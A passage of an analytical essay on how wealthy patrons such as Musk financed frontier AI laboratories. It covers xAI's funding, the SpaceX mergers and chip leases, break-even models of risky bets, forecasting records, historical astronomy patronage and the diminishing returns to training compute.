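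xAI's last private round, in January 2026, brought in $20 billion from Valor, Fidelity, Nvidia, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and others. Tesla bought $2 billion of the same class of shares. Two months earlier, Tesla's shareholders had voted on a non-binding proposal to invest in xAI. More supported it than opposed it, but so many abstained that it fell short of a majority. Tesla's board went ahead with the investment anyway. The merger turned Tesla's stake into SpaceX shares worth $2.6 billion at the flotation price.

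### How much of it was Musk's own cash

The amount is not public. The prospectus lists SpaceX's dealings with Musk since January 2023, but for xAI it includes only agreements still in effect after the merger, so it would leave out any xAI shares he had bought.

Musk probably put in a small share of the money. Even if he had bought all of the first $750 million, that would be 2.4 per cent of the $31.6 billion of preferred shares that the combined companies sold from 2023 to 2025. He would have needed a source of cash to invest much more, but he reported no sales of Tesla shares between December 2022 and the merger, and Tesla capped his borrowing against them at $3.5 billion. In May 2026 only 237,530 of his SpaceX shares, worth about $32 million, were security for personal loans. He may have sold SpaceX shares privately or had other savings, so this is not proof, but an investment of more than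 a few billion dollars would be surprising.

Musk did put a lot of his own money into the business indirectly. He spent over $20 billion on Twitter before xAI existed, and Twitter later became part of xAI.

### Building Colossus

xAI built its first large data centre, Colossus, in a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX says the first cluster was running in 122 days. It had 100,000 H100s, and xAI said it doubled the number of chips in another 92 days. Colossus II, spread over sites in Memphis and nearby Southaven, Mississippi, had its first cluster running in 91 days.

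SpaceX compares these times with an industry norm of about two years for a new 100-megawatt data centre. The comparison favours SpaceX because the two-year figure covers a complete site built on empty land, while SpaceX stops counting when the first cluster starts running. Its chips could draw 0.3 gigawatts at the end of 2024, 0.8 at the end of 2025 and about 1 gigawatt by March 2026. Work in Memphis began in the spring of 2024, so the full gigawatt took almost two years, which is the time allowed in the price list. Still, xAI could start training within months instead of waiting two years for its first chips.

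xAI moved quickly partly because it used gas turbines instead of waiting for the electricity grid. It also bought large batteries from Tesla to smooth the power supply. Tesla sold xAI $1 billion of goods and services between 2024 and April 2026. According to *SpaceX S-1. Independent Synthesis*, an unsigned digest of the prospectus, the civil rights organisation NAACP sued in April 2026, alleging that the turbines at Colossus II broke the Clean Air Act. In May it asked the court to halt the turbines while the case continues.

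SpaceX has not published a separate cost for either site, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. The AI business's capital expenditure came to $8.7 billion between the start of 2023 and March 2025, when Pilz and colleagues estimated the cost of the hardware in Colossus at about $7 billion. The figures are consistent, since the larger one also includes buildings and early spending on Colossus II.

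By March 2026 the total had reached $26.5 billion, for about 1 gigawatt. Going by Epoch AI's figures, that much capacity would cost $38 billion to $44 billion. SpaceX says it built Colossus II for much less per megawatt than usual, which may explain some of the gap. The saving is probably real but smaller than these totals imply, because at the end of 2025 the group owed suppliers $7.1 billion for property and equipment it had already received, and some of the leased chips may not appear in capital expenditure at all.

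### Two mergers

In March 2025 xAI acquired X in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, after subtracting its $12 billion of debt. xAI gained X's posts as training data, several hundred million potential users for its Grok models, and some advertising revenue. It also took on the bank loans from Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk controlled both companies, so no independent buyer had tested either price.

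The second merger was much bigger. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX took over xAI, again for shares, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. xAI's valuation was 78 times its 2025 revenue of $3.2 billion, and SpaceX's existing shareholders gave up a fifth of the combined company to acquire it. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) pointed out that xAI had billions of dollars of debt and got much of its revenue from Musk's other businesses.

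It is hard to tell whether SpaceX's shareholders lost by this, because nobody can observe whether they may have done better still without xAI. In October 2026, ABC News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% as AI business grows* (2026) put the company's value at nearly $1.95 trillion, well above the $1.25 trillion of the merger even after subtracting the cash it had raised since.

### What Starlink could and couldn't pay for

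Most of SpaceX's profit comes from Starlink, its satellite internet service. The figures below cover the AI business and the connectivity division, which is mainly Starlink. The third-quarter figures come from Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, from ABC News, and from EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

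| | 2025 | January to March 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | $3.2 billion | $0.82 billion | $7.56 billion |
| AI operating profit or loss | –$6.4 billion | –$2.5 billion | $0.43 billion |
| AI capital expenditure | $12.7 billion | $7.7 billion | $16.4 billion |
| Connectivity operating profit | $4.4 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion |

When a company buys chips, it charges their cost against profit over several years, as depreciation, so a growing AI business needs far more cash than it reports in losses. Musk's AI business lost $1.2 billion in 2025 before depreciation and some other charges. Adding its $12.7 billion of capital expenditure gives a cash need of about $14 billion.

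On the same measure, Starlink's division earned $7.2 billion in 2025 and spent $4.2 billion on satellites and other equipment. That left $3 billion, about a fifth of what AI needed. But the rocket division earned $0.7 billion and spent $3.8 billion. If the companies had already merged at the start of 2025, covering that shortfall would have left none of Starlink's surplus for AI.

Starlink's profits did more to attract outside money. Investors who might not have bought shares in xAI would buy shares in a company with a profitable satellite network, and banks would lend to it. According to the unsigned digest, SpaceX replaced most of the debt it had inherited from X and xAI with a $20 billion bridge loan, which is short-term borrowing to cover a company until it raises money another way. SpaceX's *S-1/A#1* dates the loan to 2 March, a month after the merger, and names Goldman Sachs as the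 lenders' agent. By the end of March the company owed $29.1 billion, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

SpaceX needed to go public soon. In the first quarter, its operations brought in $1 billion and its capital expenditure was $10.1 billion. At that rate, the $23.7 billion it had in cash and short-term investments at the end of March would have lasted about eight months.

SpaceX sold 555.6 million shares at $135 each in June and expected to keep $74.4 billion after fees. It listed more AI computing capacity as the first use for the money. According to the digest, the bridge loan also required SpaceX to repay it from the proceeds within six months, which would take more than a quarter of them.

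AI capital expenditure then doubled to at least $15 billion in the second quarter. SpaceX's shares fell 8 per cent when it reported total capital expenditure of $18 billion for the quarter, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026). Even so, SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports $51.3 billion of cash at the end of September, double the amount at the start of the year.

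SpaceX also used its new shares to buy Cursor, which makes AI coding software. In April it obtained an option to buy the company for $60 billion in shares, and it has since completed the purchase. Cursor's sales are part of the jump in AI revenue in the third quarter.

### Renting chips to Anthropic and Google

Most of the jump came from renting out computing capacity. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to supply Anthropic with about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, across both Colossus sites, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The fee was lower in May and June while the capacity came into use. Anthropic would pay about $44 billion over the full term. But after the first three months either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so at any time SpaceX can be sure of only about $3.75 billion in income.

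The fee works out to a little over $5 per chip-hour, compared with the $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu use. Many of the chips are probably newer and faster than the ones they priced, and the fee also covers storage and networking. The fee equals half of SpaceX's AI revenue in the third quarter and more than a third of Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure. Google also leases capacity, according to Gerut, who gives no price.

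Musk had set out to compete with these companies, so observers can see the leases as a success or as a retreat.

They are good evidence that the hardware kept its value. Anthropic's fee is $15 billion a year. By Epoch AI's figures, owning and running a gigawatt of computing capacity costs $8.5 billion a year, or $13 billion if the chips become obsolete after three years. SpaceX would cover its costs even if Anthropic were using every chip at both sites. It can also take the capacity back for its own models at three months' notice. A patron who builds a cluster that the laboratory can't use well may therefore get the money back, at least while chips are scarce.

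Revenue from before the leases shows the retreat more clearly. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) pointed out that the AI business took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, about a third less than Twitter alone once made in a quarter. In 2025 advertising on X made up 58 per cent of its revenue, according to the digest. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a letter asking why SpaceX had not discussed whether xAI's assets had lost value, given that staff had left and Musk had spoken of a need to rebuild.

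SpaceX says it has enough chips for its tenants and for Grok, and that it aims to make money from both. That may be true, but a lab that could use 325,000 more GPUs to build a leading model would have a strong reason to keep them, because the model would be worth more than the rent. By renting them to Anthropic, SpaceX is helping a competitor improve its models.

The financial case also depends on the tenants staying. If the chips Anthropic rents had cost $38 billion, as much as a full one-gigawatt site, the rent left after running costs would take about 32 months to repay them, nearly the whole lease. A slump in AI investment could lead Anthropic to give notice just as other customers were cutting back. EconoTimes reports that the analyst Craig Moffett thinks the building programme needs customers beyond the technology industry, and SpaceX has not said how much revenue it gets from them.

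### Grok's results against its cost

xAI reached the frontier quickly. It released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023. Grok 4 followed in July 2025, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its index of general ability. In the prospectus SpaceX points to Grok's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and says that Grok reached frontier level faster than other developers had reported for their models.

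That claim is about how fast xAI caught up, and xAI later fell behind. By late 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, two of which were renting chips from SpaceX.

xAI did not fall behind for lack of hardware. Its capital expenditure of $12.7 billion in 2025 was not far below OpenAI's compute budget for that year, which was about $17 billion. The comparison is loose, because chips last for several years and OpenAI mostly rents, but the two were spending on a similar scale. OpenAI had around a billion users, though, while 117 million people a month were using Grok's features in March 2026.

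Renting the compute for Grok 4's final training run would have cost between $0.5 billion and $1 billion, or 3 to 5 per cent of the AI business's capital expenditure up to the end of 2025. The rest of that spending paid for capacity that could also run experiments, serve users and train later models. SpaceX was training Grok 5 on Colossus II in June 2026, so some of the results were still to come. So far the money has bought one frontier model, a very large cluster, and a few months at or near the front.

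### What Musk's control made possible

Musk could probably have paid for xAI's first two years himself. Bloomberg valued his fortune at about $229 billion at the end of 2023, which would yield $27 billion in a year in the standard case. The AI business's capital expenditure in 2024 was about a fifth of that. But he would have had to sell more Tesla shares, and in January 2024 he was asking for more voting control of Tesla.

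Musk's control over companies did more for xAI than his cash. In 2024 CNBC reported that he had told Nvidia to send X and xAI thousands of chips that Tesla had reserved. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to put them. Few founders could have moved another company's chips to their own start-up at a time when money alone could not buy enough of them. He could also arrange both mergers without facing a rival bidder or a hostile board.

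Nobody at SpaceX can overrule Musk now. He had 85.1 per cent of the votes before the flotation and 84.4 per cent after it, on the same basis. Only holders of the class of shares with ten votes each can remove him as chief executive, and he owns more than nine-tenths of those shares. According to the digest, a shareholder needs 3 per cent of the company to sue on its behalf, a stake worth about $58 billion in October.

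Musk bears more of the risk than Zuckerberg does at Meta. He owned about 40 per cent of SpaceX after the flotation, excluding shares that he will receive only if the company meets distant targets, such as a city of a million people on Mars. By Bebchuk and Kastiel's reasoning, this larger stake should make him more cautious. For a project worth $1 billion to him personally, he would accept an expected loss to the company of up to $2.5 billion, compared with $8.3 billion for someone with a 12 per cent stake.

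By 2026 Musk could not have funded the project alone. AI capital expenditure in the third quarter was running at $66 billion a year. In the standard case he could raise $104 billion, but most of that would come from selling or pledging SpaceX shares, and Gerut reports that Musk signed an agreement before the flotation that locks up all of his shares until 2027. If he had $200 billion in other assets (an illustrative figure), he could raise about $23 billion from them, enough to cover a little over four months of that spending.

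Analysts expect SpaceX's capital expenditure to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, so it will need more money from investors, lenders and customers. SpaceX is also considering a merger with Tesla. Musk owns only about a fifth of Tesla, so its other shareholders would have a real say in whether to help pay for his AI business.

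## Why one person would pay when others hold back

Suppose an AI project costs $10 billion, and would bring its funder $200 billion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. These figures are illustrative, as are the chances and values that follow from them. If p is the chance of success, the expected payoff is p × $200 billion, which covers the cost when p is above 5 per cent. In general, a project with cost C and payoff V breaks even at

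p = C / V

Investors who put the chance of success at 2 per cent expect a $10 billion investment to return $4 billion on average, so they refuse. A patron who puts it at 10 per cent expects $20 billion and goes ahead. The project's failure would do little to show who was right, since even the patron thought failure was 90 per cent likely.

The break-even chance of success falls if the funder can recover some money after a failure. With a resale value of S, it becomes (C − S)/(V − S). If the chips could be resold for $4 billion, it drops from 5 to 3.1 per cent. At $6.1 billion, even investors who put the chance of success at 2 per cent would break even. SpaceX's leases to Anthropic are therefore relevant to anyone considering a similar project.

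### Beliefs that change the sum

The scaling hypothesis is the belief that training larger models with more compute will by itself keep producing much more capable AI. Holding this belief raises p, because it means thinking success depends mostly on spending enough rather than on a discovery that may never come. Ilya Sutskever was already making this case to Musk in 2017.

A believer in scaling also has to expect that someone will pay for the next model. Astral Codex Ten compared this to an epidemic in a post about Sam Altman's reported wish to raise $7 trillion for chips. Spending keeps growing if each generation of models is exciting enough to attract money for the next one, or useful enough to make the next one cheaper. Otherwise, the boom ends. Astral Codex Ten guessed that each generation would cost about 30 times as much as the last, with GPT-6 costing $75 billion and GPT-7 $2 trillion.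 Single training runs have cost far less than that, but investors have kept paying for the next generation.

The sooner a funder expects human-level AI, the more the payoff is worth today. Suppose the funder wants a return of 20 per cent a year. A payoff of $200 billion in three years is then worth $116 billion now, and the project breaks even if its chance of success is 8.6 per cent. If the payoff is ten years away, it is worth $32 billion now, and the break-even chance rises to 31 per cent. The patron who puts the chance of success at 10 per cent would pay in the first case but not in the second.

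The third belief is that whoever succeeds first will take most of the gain. If four laboratories ended up sharing the $200 billion equally, each project would be worth $50 billion and would need a 20 per cent chance of success to break even. A single winner could emerge if the leader used its AI to speed up its own research and pulled further ahead. But followers have copied older models cheaply, and several companies have stayed close to the frontier. Musk doesn't seem to be counting on winning. He testified at the OpenAI trial that xAI probably won't be the first to reach AGI (Robertson 2026, The Verge).

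Some people put V so high that the calculation stops being useful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs an AI investment fund, told people at dinner parties that he was saving up to buy galaxies, according to *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies* (Landymore, 2026). A payoff of $200 trillion would justify a $10 billion project at a 0.005 per cent chance of success, and nobody can estimate chances that small.

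### Who paid before these beliefs were common

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, is a useful case because people have publicly debated its beliefs about AI. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about AI, complains that as late as 2020 its funding was based on a median estimate of about 30 years to AGI. A researcher whose group Open Philanthropy had funded agreed that this fairly described its beliefs around 2020, but thought the estimate had made little difference to its grants for technical research. Open Philanthropy had seen a real chance of AGI within two decades and acted on it because so much was at stake.

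That is break-even reasoning. The public statement that Yudkowsky found inadequate gave a 10 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, and 10 per cent is enough to justify funding when V is large enough. So an early funder only had to take a small chance seriously, at a time when most people with money gave it no thought. The funder did not need to think that AGI was near, or even likely.

Others made larger and more concentrated bets before most investors had heard of large language models. Liang Wenfeng bought chips, for example, and Jaan Tallinn invested in Anthropic.

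Aschenbrenner's backers instead put money into a fund that bought shares in data-centre operators, memory-chip makers and power suppliers. Aschenbrenner left OpenAI in 2024 and published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, arguing that AGI could come much sooner than most people expected. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he then raised about $225 million for the fund, which has the same name as the essay. Its investors included the Collison brothers, who founded the payments company Stripe, and Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who had built the Andromeda cluster.

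Any rich person who expects AI to advance quickly can buy shares in the companies that will profit, keep the right to sell, and let somebody else run the laboratory. A belief in fast progress therefore doesn't explain why anyone would become a patron. The patron must also think that this particular project is a better investment than the companies whose shares are already on sale, or must want something besides money.

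### How ordinary the beliefs have become

When ChatGPT came out in 2022, dismissing language models was the norm, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators*. Far fewer people dismiss them now, and both investors and customers have put money into them. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, according to Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

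A patron no longer needs unusual beliefs to think that a billion-dollar training run might pay off, though people still disagree about the timing and how much of the gain will go to one company.

In the model, a patron makes a difference only when a project costs more than ordinary investors would pay and less than the patron would. With investors at 2 per cent and the patron at 10 per cent, the patron matters for projects costing between $4 billion and $20 billion. If investors move to 6 per cent, they will fund anything up to $12 billion, leaving the patron only projects between $12 billion and $20 billion. As the belief spreads, the projects that still need a patron get more expensive, and fewer people can afford them.

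### The most optimistic of many

Most projects need many people to agree before they go ahead, but a project funded by a patron needs only one. The patron is likely to be the potential funder who rates the project most highly.

Edward Miller described a similar effect in the stock market in 1977. Someone who thinks a share is overpriced can profit by short selling, which means borrowing the share, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. If short selling is impossible, pessimists can only avoid the share. According to *Divergence of Opinion and Risk* (2009), the price then reflects the views of the most optimistic minority, as long as they can buy all the available shares.

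For example, suppose 100 investors value a share at $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $20, and ten shares are for sale, one per buyer. The price will be roughly the tenth-highest valuation, or $126. If the standard deviation doubles to $40 because the investors disagree more, the price rises to $151, although the average valuation hasn't changed. Nobody can short a private laboratory, and if it is looking for a single patron, only the highest valuation matters.

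Suppose 100 people make independent estimates that follow a normal distribution, and the buyer is the person with the highest estimate. The chance that one estimate is less than x standard deviations above the average is Φ(x), the area under the bell curve to the left of x, so the chance that all 100 are below that point is Φ(x)¹⁰⁰. This equals one half when Φ(x) is 0.9931, at x = 2.46. The buyer's estimate therefore has an even chance of being more than 2.46 standard deviations above the average, and its mean is 2.51 standard deviations above.

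If the 2 per cent investors are right, the $10 billion project is really worth $4 billion. If 100 people estimate that value and their estimates have a standard deviation of $3 billion, the highest will be about $11.5 billion. The person who made that estimate would fund the project and, on average, lose $6 billion.

| People able to pay | Highest estimate, in standard deviations above the average | Chance that at least one would fund it |
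|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 5% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 50% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 90% |

About 30 Americans could pay for the most expensive frontier run on rented chips within a year, but only Musk and Bezos could pay for a one-gigawatt cluster. Over-optimism is a bigger worry with the cheaper projects because more people could make the mistake. With a cluster, the two men's own views matter much more than this statistical effect. Billionaires also read the same essays and invest in each other's funds, which makes their estimates less independent. The highest estimate is therefore closer to the average, but they are also more likely to be wrong together.

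### Two curses

Auction theorists call this problem the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner of an auction may well have paid too much, because every other potential bidder thought the item was worth less. A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding below their own estimate.

The winner of an auction bears the loss from a mistaken bid, but a mistake in building an AI system could affect everybody. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and any one of whom could take some action alone. Despite their good intentions, if each follows their own judgement, the group will take the action more often than it should, because the most optimistic member's approval is enough. If 30 patrons all want to build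 a safe AI system but 29 think that trying would make matters worse, the thirtieth can still go ahead.

Their remedy, the principle of conformity, is for each person to give weight to the group's judgement before acting alone. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people suffer less from the curse if they take into account what other people's inaction implies. For a patron, that means finding out who has already looked at the project and turned it down. A refusal from someone who studied the plans and could have paid is a reason to think again. The inaction of thousands of other billionaires is very weak evidence against the project, since most couldn't afford it and few would have considered it.

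*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a more basic objection, which is that both curses assume the average estimate is about right. If a shared prejudice lowers all 100 people's estimates of a project by 2.5 standard deviations, the most optimistic of them will be about right.

### Whether the optimists were right about AI

The average forecast has underestimated the speed of AI progress. Todd compared forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, though most of what they expected within six months happened within six to eighteen months.

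In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of those problems in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that estimate. Eric Schmidt, the billionaire former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who had predicted such progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

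Even *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers found extreme, has held up well. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the scenario described. It put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic's actual figure was about $65 billion.

But among people who already took AI seriously, more optimism did not always mean more accuracy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Those people did about as well as the ones who expected such machines later. The group's median forecasts were close on most tests of AI ability but much too low on revenue ($16 billion, against an actual $30.4 billion).

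Specific events are even harder to predict. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025. Of these, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. A patron is usually betting on a specific event, because the bet depends on what one laboratory will do by a certain date.

For a patron, p is the chance that AI advances as hoped multiplied by the chance that this project captures the gain if it does. If the first is 50 per cent and the second is 10 per cent, p is 5 per cent, the threshold in the $10 billion example. The optimists have a good record on the first chance, but that record is weak evidence about the second. Musk, for example, was right that AI would matter enormously, but xAI's Grok still fell behind.

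Aschenbrenner was right about the demand for data centres but still nearly lost his fund. It had borrowed heavily, and by some reports held about $4 of investments for every $1 of its investors' money. At that ratio, a 16 per cent fall in the investments wipes out about 65 per cent of the investors' money. In July 2026 AI shares dropped, the banks made margin calls, and he had to sell most of his public shares to Citadel, a much larger investment firm. The fund's assets fell from $45 billion to around $10 billion, according to *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026).

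Whether this counts as a failed bet depends on the starting date. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) reports that the fund lost 65 per cent in the quarter but was still up 88.5 per cent for the year to September, so it had grown more than fivefold in the first half of the year. Someone who invested in January was still well ahead, while an investor who joined at the end of June lost about two-thirds of their money.

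The record supports a patron who thinks investors are too slow to believe in AI. But by late 2026, patrons and investors usually disagree about a particular laboratory, and the record gives the patron much less support on that question.

### What another billion is worth

In the model so far, a patron cares only about expected profit. But an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. Economists often represent this by assuming that well-being depends on the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling of wealth increases well-being by the same amount.

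On that assumption, someone with $20 billion should fund the $10 billion project only if the chance of success is above 23 per cent, because failure would cost them half of what they have. With $376 billion, Bezos's fortune in November 2026, the threshold is 6.2 per cent, just above the simple model's 5 per cent. Greater wealth therefore makes low odds more acceptable, but the bet is still unattractive to someone who thinks the chance of success is below the threshold.

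Wealth has a much bigger effect on how much people will pay for things they want for their own sake. Losing $10 billion would take 2.7 per cent of Bezos's fortune, the same share that someone with $200,000 would lose by spending about $5,300. Many people with $200,000 spend that much on a holiday or a hobby without expecting a financial return. If a patron as rich as Bezos agrees with the market that the $10 billion project is worth $4 billion, he only has to want it enough to pay the other $6 billion, or 1.6 per cent of his fortune.

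### Fear of a rival, and safety

Musk's sworn testimony about his motives is mostly about Google. At the OpenAI trial in 2026, he described asking Google co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports Musk's account that Page thought this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for minding. Musk then asked himself, "What would be the opposite of Google? An open-source nonprofit." The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Musk said Google had all the money, computers and talent in AI at the time.

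This kind of motive adds a term to the break-even model. Suppose a patron would pay $100 billion to stop one rival from controlling the most powerful AI, and thinks the project would make that outcome 6 percentage points less likely. The project is then worth an extra $6 billion to the patron, which is just enough to offset the market's low valuation of it. The patron doesn't have to expect to win, so Musk's remark about xAI's chances is consistent with his spending.

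Fear of a rival can also grow as people act on it, because each new laboratory gives the others another rival to worry about. Musk helped start OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Robertson reports that Musk wrote in an email that he had "lost confidence" in OpenAI for that role and would try through Tesla instead. He later founded xAI to compete with both OpenAI and Google.

Concern for safety can be hard to separate from the profit motive. Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all", according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he argued the way to prevent this was to keep AI away from anyone trying to make money from it, and that he later acknowledged xAI is a for-profit company.

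Musk also had a legal reason to stress his charitable intentions, since his case depended on them. His actions at the time are better evidence of his motives. Someone looking only for profit would have wanted shares in return for his gifts, and Musk took none. But the gifts came to about 0.3 per cent of his fortune in early 2017, and that year he wanted control of a for-profit OpenAI. His later regret is also partly about money. He told the court he was "a fool who provided them free funding", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*. He was probably sincerely afraid of AI and also wanted to be in charge of it, and someone with both motives would naturally want to fund a laboratory of his own.

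### Curiosity and legacy

Alexander MacDonald, an economist who has worked for NASA, studied how Americans paid for astronomy before the government took over most spending on space. In a talk on his book *The Long Space Age*, MacDonald (2018) separates two motives. Intrinsic motivation is interest in the thing itself. Signalling is doing something costly to show other people what you are like. A signal works because it is hard to fake, so a high price is an advantage for signalling.

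Percival Lowell, who came from a wealthy Boston family, was clearly motivated by curiosity. He built his own observatory to look for life on Mars and spent a quarter of his yearly income on it. After he received a larger inheritance, the share fell to 10 per cent. If Lowell is typical, patrons' spending on their curiosity grows more slowly than their fortunes, so the recent jump in billionaires' wealth will have increased that spending by less than one might expect.

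Liang has described DeepSeek in much the same way. In a 2023 interview with the Chinese news site 36Kr, he said curiosity was a motive and compared buying chips to a family buying a piano because they can afford it and someone is eager to play.

James Lick, the richest man in California in the 1870s, wanted to be remembered. He left 17.5 per cent of his estate to build an observatory with the largest telescope in the world, on condition that he be buried under it. Charles Yerkes, a Chicago financier whom the public despised, paid for an even larger telescope in the 1890s. The Space Review suggests that such donors acted out of personal interest, or perhaps to repair a bad reputation. A patron who wants a monument will care about having the largest machine and about whose name is on it, even if a smaller one would do as well.

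### How often rich people have done this before

MacDonald's data also give a rough idea of how common such patrons are. He lists 40 American observatories and endowments between 1820 and 1940, and private money paid for 96.6 per cent of their cost. He converts each cost into the same share of the 2015 economy. Lick's $700,000 becomes $1.5 billion, and the Palomar observatory, which the Rockefeller Foundation began paying for in 1928, comes to $1.2 billion. No other project on the list exceeds $1 billion.

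Fourteen of the entries date from 1871 to 1895, and six of those cost more than $200 million in MacDonald's terms. A survey in 1892 counted 4,047 American millionaires, whom he treats as equivalent to modern billionaires. That is about one gift to astronomy above $200 million for every 675 millionaires over 25 years. One of the six gifts exceeded $1 billion.

At the same rates, about five of the world's 3,300 billionaires would be willing to spend a few hundred million dollars on a scientific project they cared about, and about one would be willing to spend more than a billion. The true rate per person was lower, because people gained and lost fortunes over those 25 years and some of the projects had several donors. But the rate covers only astronomy, and the same millionaires also paid for universities and libraries.

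AI has already done better than telescopes at attracting wealthy backers, probably because an AI laboratory might make its owner richer and a telescope could not. Paul Allen, Liang, Bezos and Musk have all paid for AI laboratories within little more than a decade, though Bezos and Musk have not said how much of their own money they used.

The observatories were also small next to a one-gigawatt cluster. In an economy of 2026's size, Lick's would cost about $2.6 billion, the price of one frontier run on rented chips. All 40 projects together would cost around $17 billion, less than half the price of one cluster. Donors moved by scientific curiosity and the wish for a monument have therefore paid for projects on the scale of a training run, but never for anything close to the size of a cluster. If someone as rich as Bezos left the same share of his fortune as Lick did, the bequest would be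 $66 billion, enough for a cluster, but a laboratory can't plan around money that arrives only when the donor dies.

Private money could also be unreliable. Leander McCormick promised the University of Virginia an observatory in 1870, then lost much of his wealth and paid less than half the cost. The observatory wasn't finished until 1885.

Success did not necessarily make a patron more generous, either. Robert Goddard, who flew the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, relied largely on money from the Guggenheim family in the 1930s. When one of his rockets reached 2.3 kilometres, his backers, who were paying because the work interested them, encouraged him to go higher but kept his budget at about $20,000 a year. In Germany, Wernher von Braun's team reached a similar height in 1934, and the army responded by building it a huge research centre.

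## When the money buys progress and when it is wasted

More money may help an AI laboratory less than it would have helped Robert Goddard's rocket research, because each extra dollar of compute improves a model less than the one before, and some of what a laboratory needs takes years to get at any price.

### What ten times the compute buys

Developers follow pre-training with a number called the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the results:

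loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. No amount of training removes the 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms follow power laws, so multiplying N or D by ten always cuts its term by a fixed percentage.

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, the number of model parameters times the number of training tokens. If a developer splits compute optimally between the two, the part of the loss that scaling can remove is proportional to compute^−0.154. Ten times the compute therefore cuts this part of the loss by 30 per cent, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute.

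For a run of Grok 4's size, which costs about $1 billion on rented chips, the formula gives a removable loss of 0.085. A $10 billion run would lower it to 0.060, and a $100 billion run to 0.042. The first step costs an extra $9 billion and the second an extra $90 billion, so each dollar in the second step reduces the loss by about a fourteenth as much. The formula comes from much smaller models, so these values are only illustrative.

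But customers pay for the work a model can do, not for lower loss, and a small drop in loss can come with abilities that earlier models lacked. A slightly better model may also win most of the customers. The financial return on training therefore may not diminish even when each extra dollar reduces loss by less.

If methods improve by a factor of 3 a year, ten times the compute is worth about two years of improvement in methods. But the leading developers have also been increasing their training compute fivefold a year, which makes the combined gain fifteenfold a year. A patron who pays for ten times their compute would therefore be ahead by log 10 / log 15, or 0.85 of a year, which is about ten months.

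### What money cannot buy quickly

In early 2026 chips were hard to get at any price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. When the firm looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out.

A patron also has to get the right kind of chips. According to *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)*, a large reasoning model generates text much more slowly if it doesn't fit within one or a few groups of closely linked chips. H100s come in groups of 8, which are too small for many frontier models, while Nvidia's newer racks link 72. Someone who buys older chips at a bargain price may find that they run large reasoning models slowly.

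Electricity is a small part of the cost of training but can take the longest to arrange. In 2024 Epoch AI expected power to limit the size of training runs by 2030, before chip manufacturing did. A funder willing to pay for new power stations could get much more power, but only by planning three to five years ahead.

Pay attracts researchers, but it doesn't immediately make a new team work well. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) recounts that Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages, but Meta was still trying to catch up in May 2026.

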